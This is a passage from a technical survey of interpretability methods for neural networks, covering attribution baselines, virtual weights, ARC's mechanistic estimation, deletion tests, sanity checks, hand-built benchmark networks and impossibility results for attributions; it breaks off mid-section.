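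### What is the baseline in these methods?

It is tempting to describe the programme as a series of changing baselines, from a component set to zero, to a random range of removals, to the most damaging ones. The papers support the first part of this directly. The APD paper presents its attribution as an estimate of the effect of removing a component and calls the all-zero weight vector a "null mechanism". In SPD and VPD, zero is still the far end of the range. What changed is how much of the space between the full network and the reduced one the researchers test:

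| Method | What stands for absence | What the method compares |
|---|---|---|
| LIB | an activation of zero, including the constant for the biases | the gradient along a straight path from zero |
| APD | a parameter component set to zero | a gradient estimate for each component, then one run without the low-ranked ones |
| L3D | none, since the reference is another input's output | gradients of the distance between two outputs |
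| SPD | any amount of removal that the importance allows | random combinations |
| VPD | the same range as in SPD | random combinations and the most damaging ones found |

The term "baseline" fits SPD and VPD only loosely. A baseline usually fixes a difference in output that the attributions divide up, but neither method divides up such a difference. Their removals are closer to a test that the decomposition has to pass. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of a subcomponent should leave the output nearly unchanged, not that the subcomponent produced 95% of the output.

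Zero is easier to defend as a baseline for weights than for pixels or activations. A weight has the same value on every input, so neither a dataset average nor a matched prompt can supply a different baseline. If the components sum to the network, leaving one out of the sum is a natural way to remove it. But nobody trained the reduced network, and its behaviour may be as unrepresentative as a photograph with pixels blacked out.

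VPD still requires choosing a comparison. The same decomposition looks fairly sound after 20 steps of adversarial search and broken after 160, and the same prediction needs six subcomponents or 150 depending on which removals count. Anyone reporting a VPD result has to state how the removals were chosen and how long the search ran, for the same reason that IG users have to state the baseline.

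## Can a small network be explained completely?

Attributions that sum exactly to one output may not help us predict any other. Suppose two small networks should both give a positive output whenever x₁ is larger than x₂:

f = 2x₁ − 2x₂

g = 2x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂ in both networks, and both outputs are 4. If we draw the two inputs independently from a standard normal distribution, f always gets the comparison right, but g is wrong for one pair in eight because it treats every negative x₂ as zero.

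Two research groups are looking for explanations that would distinguish f from g. Researchers at Anthropic try to read a network's weights as a description that holds for every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, wants to calculate a network's average performance from its weights. Neither group has fully explained a trained network with more than a few dozen parameters.

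### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. Suppose a token adds the vector (1, 2) to the stream, and the model computes the logit of a possible next token by taking the dot product of the stream with (3, −1). The virtual weight between the two tokens is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) worked out all such weights for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation and biases so that every direct path is a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP's neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. They added the transcoder's errors back as a correction and did not try to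 explain them.

The resulting virtual weights connect tokens, positions, features and logits, either directly or through one of the four attention heads. Another group of virtual weights determines how strongly one token attends to another. In total there are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

The model cannot set all of these virtual weights independently, because they all pass through a stream with only 256 dimensions. In the toy model of superposition described earlier, the overlaps between the five directions are virtual weights of this kind, linking unrelated features. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

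A list of each path's largest contribution can leave out the right answer. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The direct path as a whole scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" is the only token that all three score fairly highly.

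### How useful is each weight?

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight w that feeds a single logit, it is

½ · average of (s · w)² · p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the source and p is the model's probability for the target token. Where the source is present (s = 1), a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores only 0.0000045. This is why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" has so little effect.

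*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. Removing a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 lowers that probability to 0.27. The loss rises by 0.62 if the token was correct and falls by 0.38 if it was not, so the weight is helpful if the token is correct more than 38% of the time, and harmful otherwise.

Both scores use zero as the baseline for the weight and leave the other weights in place. Both are averages over the training text, using about 537 million tokens for effectiveness and a billion for most helpfulness estimates, so a weight that matters only in rare contexts can get a low score. As with other ablations, the effect of removing many weights together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

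Saturation was a problem here too, because gradient-based attribution would be zero for a negative weight that keeps a feature switched off. For each weight that feeds into a feature, the team therefore recomputed the feature's activation without that weight.

### How much of the network is interference?

In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. If we count the last two groups as interference, it makes up slightly more than half of the weights. The exact share depends on the cutoff we choose, because many of the averages are too close to zero to matter. The combined harm of the harmful weights in the sample was only about a thirteenth of the combined benefit of the helpful ones.

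Removing the least effective weights shows how many the model can do without. The full model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for assigning equal probability to every token.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Even the last row leaves 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They doubt that a better score would help much and think the problem is the choice of units. Describing tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, might need far fewer connections.

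### Can we read linear effects straight from the weights?

A feature's largest weights sometimes explain what it does. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights favour Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, although some harmful weights stay near the top.

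A large weight can also mislead when another effect cancels it. One feature responds to line breaks in repetitive computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, which almost cancels the direct effect. The feature depends mainly on attention, which indicates the presence of code, and on strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which keep it from responding to them. The weight from the line break itself is only weakly positive.

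A large virtual weight is therefore a real part of the computation but weak evidence that the connection matters. Effectiveness is better evidence, at least at the top of the ranking. Within each group of weights, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. But computing effectiveness requires running the model on a large amount of text, so this method does not explain the model from its weights alone. Turner and colleagues also say that their scores do not scale well to the largest models.

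### Explanation as prediction

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, sets a stricter standard. It defines an explanation of a trained model as a "mechanistic estimate" of the model's loss, or in practice its accuracy. Such an estimate is deduced from the model's structure rather than obtained by sampling, which means running the model on some inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest.

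*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a model that outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of the model's structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis provides no reason to expect the same output on the untested inputs. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

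An estimate can be mechanistic and still be poor. If a model has to choose one of ten positions, we could guess without examining the model that it is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore judges estimates by their squared error for a given amount of computation. The method to beat is random sampling, whose squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

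The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) other test is surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once we have it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this test to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs. The circuit has two halves, which feed into a final OR gate.

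| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which is TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has AND, the other also has OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because it makes one half the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

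Only the last explanation in the table amounts to a proof. ARC does not require proofs, because a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, and for large networks its guarantees become too loose to be useful. ARC instead assumes that there is no further structure until someone points it out. This allows estimates where proofs are not possible, but new evidence can overturn those estimates.

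An attribution can satisfy completeness and still fail both of ARC's tests. The attributions for f and g at (3, 1) are exact, but they give no reason to expect an accuracy of 100% for one network and 87.5% for the other.

### AlgZoo

AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to identify the position of the second-largest.

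| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How much ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but 1 in 13,000 | everything |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less everything |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | the role of 5 of the 16 hidden neurons |

The smallest of the three networks has no biases and is linear within each of six regions. In each region, the difference between its two logits is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive. Gradient × input would give exactly these two terms for a single input, but ARC's explanation covers all six regions. In four of them, the larger coefficient guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a thin wedge around the line x₁ = x₂. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

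This takes a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The total surprise is about 40 bits, and more than half comes from checking that the coefficients nearly match in two regions. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the amount of optimisation that produced the network.

Checking every region is impractical in deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

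That approach was not enough for the 432-parameter network. ARC found that one neuron tracks the largest number so far (or zero, if all are negative), while others track the largest number with one recent entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, which many people would call a good understanding of the task. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, and it did not account for the errors in its approximations. It therefore cannot adequately explain the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, and would consider an estimate that matched sampling "a major research breakthrough".

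ARC had not solved the problem by June 2026, when *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) still described such estimates as challenging even for tiny trained models.

### Wide random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a network with a particular set of random weights and estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

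For one neuron, this is a textbook calculation. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, then x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 2, and the average of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.56. The difficulty is that the neuron's output is no longer normally distributed, and the next layer combines many such outputs. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer by its cumulants. These include the means and covariances, as well as higher-order statistics that are zero for a normal distribution. The method has four steps:

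1. Begin with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. At each matrix multiplication, combine the cumulants according to the weights.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by polynomials and use them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, report the mean.

To estimate how two neurons' outputs vary together, the approximation's leading term multiplies the covariance of their inputs by each neuron's average slope. Integrated gradients also uses average slopes, but it averages them along one line instead of over a distribution of inputs. The distribution plays the role of a baseline here, so a different distribution would give a different estimate.

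Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. They tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
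|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The current code is less impressive in actual running time, because minor operations take up most of it.

The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. This matters to ARC because it aims to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it happen.

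### What is missing for trained networks?

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The much harder step is updating the estimate as training changes the weights. Training can create structure that low-order cumulants do not capture, so ARC hopes to build the explanation during training by tracking what each step adds. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained.

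Such an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. ARC accepts this because an algorithm would use the explanation. Even complete success might therefore not give people the understanding that most interpretability researchers want. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also points out that the methods need a mathematical description of the inputs, but for a system like ChatGPT we have only many examples.

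In December 2026, ARC also gave up on one way of making its standard precise. It had conjectured that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by a certain margin, which might have formally replaced the vague word "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that mechanistic methods can do as well as sampling.

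### Is a complete explanation worth the effort?

Attribution has the narrower aim of explaining a single output, but it takes only a few passes, even in a model with billions of parameters. The roughly 100 neurons that control verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to change its choice of verb, though they do not explain the model's loss. Someone who wants to know why a classifier mislabelled one photograph does not need an estimate of its accuracy on all photographs.

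Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly. ARC released AlgZoo partly in response to the debate over reverse-engineering, arguing that researchers who hope to understand large language models fully should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters.

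Answering the narrower question is not enough when the concern is behaviour nobody has observed, because an attribution needs an output to explain. ARC's programme is aimed at that case, but in *Returning to ARC* its executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less likely than not that finding them is feasible.

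## How can an attribution be tested?

Completeness, the requirement that attributions add up exactly to the change in output, is only a minimal check, because attributions can meet it and still credit the wrong features. For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attributions, so researchers delete the highest-ranked features and see how the output changes, repeat the analysis on untrained networks, or build networks whose workings they already know. These tests have exposed real failures, but deletion tests depend on a baseline of their own, and success on a hand-built network may not carry over to a trained one. For some questions about a network's behaviour, it has also been proved that no complete and linear method can reliably give the answer.

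### Deleting and inserting features

For an image, a deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, such as black, and run the network again.
3. Continue down the ranking until none of the original image remains.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area is small. An insertion test instead starts from an image made only of fill values and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a large area is better. The scores for Spectral IG given earlier combine the two tests.

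The tester has to choose what replaces the deleted pixels. This replacement is a second baseline, separate from the one used to compute the attribution, and it can determine which attribution method scores best.

The function f = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 9 at (6, 1). Gradient × input assigns 6 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, so it ranks x₁ first, while the plain gradient, (1, 3), ranks x₂ first. If deleted inputs are replaced with zero, deleting x₁ lowers the output to 3 and deleting x₂ lowers it to 6, so gradient × input gives the better ranking. If the replacement values are (5, 0) instead, deleting x₁ lowers the output to 8 and deleting x₂ lowers it to 6, so the plain gradient gives the better ranking.

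In a linear model, deleting a feature by replacing it with a fill value lowers the output by the feature's contribution, measured with the fill value as the baseline. A deletion test therefore favours attribution methods whose baseline matches the fill value.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that gradient × input, IG, occlusion and RISE all minimise the deletion score on linear models when the fill is zero. Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and measures the effect. RISE hides random parts and scores each feature by the average output when that feature is visible. If we hide each feature in the example half the time, the average output is 7.5 when x₁ is visible and 6 when x₂ is visible, so RISE also ranks x₁ first.

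Picard and colleagues then replaced the zero fill with uniform noise, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each "deleted" feature. With this change, the optimal methods are plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The noise changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever the feature's value. In the example, that is 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Both changes are increases because the noise is positive on average, so ranking by gradient here identifies the feature that changes the output fastest, not the one that lowers it fastest.

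Adding noise to a value leaves the original value in place, so it measures how sensitive the output is to that value, while replacing the value with zero measures its contribution. This is partly why different methods score best on the two tests.

### Which fill should a tester use for images?

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a ResNet50 classifier. Their 11 fills included constant colours, noise, local averages, and versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly with the fill, both for ResNet50 and for a vision transformer. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore pick a fill that favours it.

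Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this is weak evidence that they are correct. The team measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Insertion may mainly give high scores to methods that quickly turn the fill back into something like a photograph.

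A good fill should remove information without making the image unfamiliar, and none of the existing fills did both well. Most still led the network to predict some class confidently even when they covered the entire image. A second network can paint in a realistic replacement, but it may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the test deletes the snow, the second network may paint more snow in its place.

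To address this, the team creates a separate fill image for each classifier. They search for an image that sets every activation in the second-to-last layer to zero, so that only the last layer's biases affect the logits. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only its phase. This fill removed more information than existing fills while staying closer to the training data.

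The remedy improves the fill but doesn't show which attribution method is right. Zero activations don't always produce a neutral prediction, because the last layer's biases can differ between classes. The search may also stop before it finds the best image. Until there is a better reason to trust one fill, a ranking of methods that holds under several fills is more convincing than a high score under one.

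### Would an untrained network give the same explanation?

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed another kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed its attributions. They also trained networks on random labels, which carry no information about the classes. The tests identified methods whose attributions depended on the input image but hardly on what the network had learned.

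An untrained network can produce a convincing attribution map because the attribution depends on the input as well as the weights. With gradient × input, a pixel with a value of zero gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, and a pixel with a large value tends to get a large attribution. The map can therefore trace the outline of an object that the network has never learned to recognise.

Grundy (2026) faced the same problem with genes in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*. Grundy trained a classifier to distinguish 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test data. Gradient × input identified well-known markers of particular tissues, such as the gene for the liver protein albumin. Its gene lists had 54 statistically significant associations with published gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity.

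Ranking genes by their average activity, or by the attributions of an untrained network, also gave meaningful associations beyond those of the random lists. The associations alone therefore can't show that the attributions reflect the trained classifier, though such results would normally count as good evidence for them.

Grundy next replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin, the classifier's lead for the right class, fell:

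| How the genes were ranked | Fall in margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| IG | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradients | less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's attributions did best, so they contain information about what it learned. But for gradient × input, the untrained network's ranking achieved 70% of the fall. Reporting only the 28.6 would exaggerate how much of the result came from training.

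The result for plain gradients does not mean that the gradients were wrong, because this test measures something closer to contribution than to sensitivity.

The lists of marker genes also varied when Grundy retrained the classifier from different random starting points, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23 between lists. This index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, two lists of ten genes that share four have an index of 4/16 = 0.25.

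Lists of important genes can differ between networks even when the attributions are accurate, because several genes can carry the same information and different networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data. For any model in which one feature ranks above the other, there is then an equally accurate model with the order reversed. In simulations, the order flipped about half the time. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter for a cancer should therefore compare several networks.

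### Untrained networks as a statistical control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them accordingly. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

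A correction for multiple tests would have removed the false brain responses found in a scan of a dead salmon. The correction does not help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a randomised network. To check this, researchers can run the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. If k of them do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). If none of 20 randomised networks scores as well, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

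The choice of control determines what the test can rule out. A fully randomised network shows what the architecture and the data produce without training. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. Several of these controls need no retraining and take no more compute than a forward pass, so they are practical even for large models.

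*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards beating a random network as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well. One piece of evidence is that researchers can alter an image so that the output stays the same while the attribution map changes almost arbitrarily. The objection is stronger against the conclusions people draw from attributions than against the attributions themselves. For a fixed network, input, baseline and path, IG gives a single set of numbers, but those numbers may be compatible with many accounts of how the network works.

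### Networks with known answers

Attribution patching can be checked against exact patching, which gives the right answer for any component a researcher has time to test. Most other attributions have no such reference. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) therefore set the weights of 14 networks by hand in *WOMBAT*, so they knew which parts of the input each network used.

Each network detects whether a molecule contains a particular small arrangement of atoms, called a motif. It represents the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links, and each layer passes information between neighbouring atoms. The networks made no mistakes when tested on millions of real molecules, so if an attribution method credits the wrong atoms, the cause can't be a shortcut the network learned.

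The design also makes zero a well-justified baseline, unlike black in a photograph. If we set an atom's features to zero, it neither sends nor receives information, and the network behaves as if the atom weren't there.

The team counted a method as perfect on a network if it ranked all motif atoms above all other atoms in every test molecule containing the motif. They tried two versions of each network's final step. One outputs the strongest match anywhere in the molecule, and the other combines the matches and caps the result at 1.

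| Method | Networks with perfect rankings, strongest match | Networks with perfect rankings, capped output |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Gradient × input | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Plain gradient | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

When a molecule contains several copies of the motif, the first version passes the gradient back to only one of them, so the others get no credit. In the capped version, the output is flat once the motif is present. This is the saturation problem again, and both methods that use only the gradient at the actual input fail because of it.

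IG still made mistakes on the capped networks. For one motif, about 15% of IG's rankings were imperfect. For another, IG ranked an irrelevant carbon atom above part of the motif in two molecules.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 if the motif is present and 0 if not, let c be 1 if an unrelated atom is present and 0 if not, and let the output be min(1, 2m(1 + c)). For every real molecule the output equals m, so c has no effect. But IG's path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through fractional values. At the point (t, t), the output is 2t(1 + t) until it reaches the cap of 1 at t ≈ 0.37. The slope in c is 2t before the cap and 0 after it, so c gets an attribution of about 0.37² ≈ 0.13, and m gets the remaining 0.87.

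IG is correct about this function, which depends on c at fractional values, but misleading about molecules, which contain only whole atoms. Matuszek and colleagues exploited the same weakness by rebuilding one network so that it gave the same predictions on molecules but passed redundant information between neighbours. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in the original network but spread credit to atoms outside the motif in the rebuilt one.

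A method that does well on these hand-built networks may still fail on trained ones. Matuszek and colleagues say it is an open question how often the failures occur in trained networks, and they warn against using the benchmark mainly as a leaderboard. The hand-built networks have an unusual architecture and detect only motifs without rings. The quality of the explanations changed when the team tried a more conventional design. Failures are more informative than successes because they prove that a method can go wrong for a specific reason, which researchers can then look for elsewhere.

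### When attributions cannot do better than guessing

As mentioned earlier, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that identical attributions can hide opposite behaviour near the input. An example with a single feature shows how. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two functions:

- f(x) = x, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- g(x), which rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = ½ and then falls to 1 at x = 1.

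Both outputs change by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and, if g keeps sloping downward, lowers g. Someone who sees only the attribution must predict the same effect for both functions, and will be wrong about one of them.

Functions that respond identically to small changes near an input can also have different attributions there. If a third function equals f near x = 1 but outputs −5 at the baseline, its attribution is 6.

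The theorem extends this argument to many features under four conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
2. The question concerns what happens when a feature moves within some range around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.
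3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.
4. The user sees only the attributions and needs a rule that works for every model in the class.

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models whose output falls as a feature rises. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it detects such a model, and its specificity is the lowest probability with which it correctly clears a model whose output rises. The theorem states that

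sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A rule that detects every falling model with probability at least 0.9 must therefore also raise a false alarm for some rising model with probability at least 0.9. Flipping a biased coin, without using the attribution, would do just as well.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. For small enough changes to the input, they correctly distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that has almost no effect. IG can fail at this even for tiny changes, because its attributions also depend on how the function behaves far from the input, near the baseline.

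### Does the theorem matter in practice?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce networks as awkward as g. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the correct answers by changing the value by up to 10% of the feature's range.

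IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. IG and SHAP therefore failed in practice on these questions. However, testing single pixels is demanding for an image network, and the experiments did not test whether attributions identify larger regions.

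A second reply is that the theorem evaluates IG as a measure of sensitivity, but IG is designed to measure contribution. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them. This is a fair defence of IG, but it doesn't justify reading a positive attribution as advice to raise or lower a feature, as many people do.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations are uninformative because of the complexity of the models rather than the choice of method. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than its prediction on the current input already does. By this standard, even plain gradients are uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, because its slope can change immediately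 away from the point where we measured it. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

Gradients and SHAP both become informative when we know that the model is simple enough. For gradients, this means limits on the slope and curvature, and for SHAP, a limit on the depth of the trees. A user who receives such limits along with the explanation can draw conclusions that the explanation alone would not support.

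A limit on curvature can help IG as well. In the one-feature case, suppose the average slope between 0 and 1 is 3, and the slope can change by at most 2 per unit. The slope at x = 1 must then lie between 2 and 4, so raising the feature slightly will raise the output. Limiting only the steepness is not enough, because g, whose slopes are 3 and −1, satisfies any limit of 3 or more and is still indistinguishable from f. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under a limit on steepness. For a deep network, whose gradients fluctuate sharply, a useful limit on curvature may be hard to establish, especially if the baseline is far away.

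To learn how a model behaves near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running it on many nearby inputs instead of relying on an attribution. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels. If the model's steepness is limited, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so the method works better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching a whole image.

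## What do other interpretability methods show that linear attribution does not?

Linear attribution gives each component one number, which cannot show that two components matter only in combination or what either one represents. Other methods can address both limitations, but they need more model runs, extra training or labelled examples. Most also depend on a comparison that works like a baseline.

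### Explanations from altered inputs

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they also work on decision trees and on some commercial models whose weights are secret. Both methods replace random parts of the input, run the model on each altered version, and fit a formula with one term per feature:

g(m) = φ₀ + φ₁m₁ + … + φₙmₙ.

Here mᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its actual value and 0 if that value is replaced, and φᵢ is the feature's attribution. LIME fits the formula by regression, giving more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original and keeping only a few features. SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders of the features or by a regression in which g must match the model exactly when all features are present and when all are absent.

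The replacement values serve as the baseline. They might be a mask token in a text, a grey patch in an image or values from other rows in a table. With one fixed set of replacements, SHAP estimates Baseline Shapley. The software's default replacement is also a baseline.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), keeping each feature or replacing it with zero gives four versions of the input. The table compares the true outputs with the predictions of an unweighted regression (the simplest form of LIME) and of the Shapley values.

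| Inputs kept | True output | Regression | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −¼ | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| x₂ only | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| both | 1 | ¾ | 1 |

Both methods give each input an attribution of ½. If the replacement for x₂ is 1 instead of 0, both give x₁ the full credit.

Unlike a list of gradients, the fitted formula predicts the output for any altered input, so we can measure how accurate it is. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output. In the table, R² is 2/3 for the regression and 1/3 for the Shapley values. For a product of three inputs, R² for the Shapley values is −0.9, which is worse than guessing the average.

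The same thing happens with real models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note that SHAP had scored below zero in earlier tests on language models, so they used the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, as their additive comparison. The test counts every altered input equally, and most of those are missing about half their features, whereas SHAP must exactly fit the input with all its features and the input with none. The low scores are therefore not a strong objection to using Shapley values to divide credit.

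### What a sum of single contributions cannot express

The functions x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at a baseline of zero. Any complete and symmetric method attributes ½ to each input for both functions. But removing x₁ by setting it to 0 lowers the product to 0 and the average only to ½, a difference that the attributions do not show.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) recovers the interaction between inputs by applying integrated gradients (IG) twice, a method called Integrated Hessians. The attribution of x₁ is a function of all the inputs, so a second application of IG can divide it among them. For x₁x₂, the first application gives x₁ an attribution of x₁x₂/2, and the second splits this equally between x₁ and x₂, giving each x₁x₂/4. For the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, the first application gives x₁ an attribution of x₁/2, which depends on x₁ alone,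 so the second assigns none of it to x₂.

| At (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x₁ with x₁ | x₁ with x₂ | x₂ with x₁ | x₂ with x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

For two different features, the general formula is

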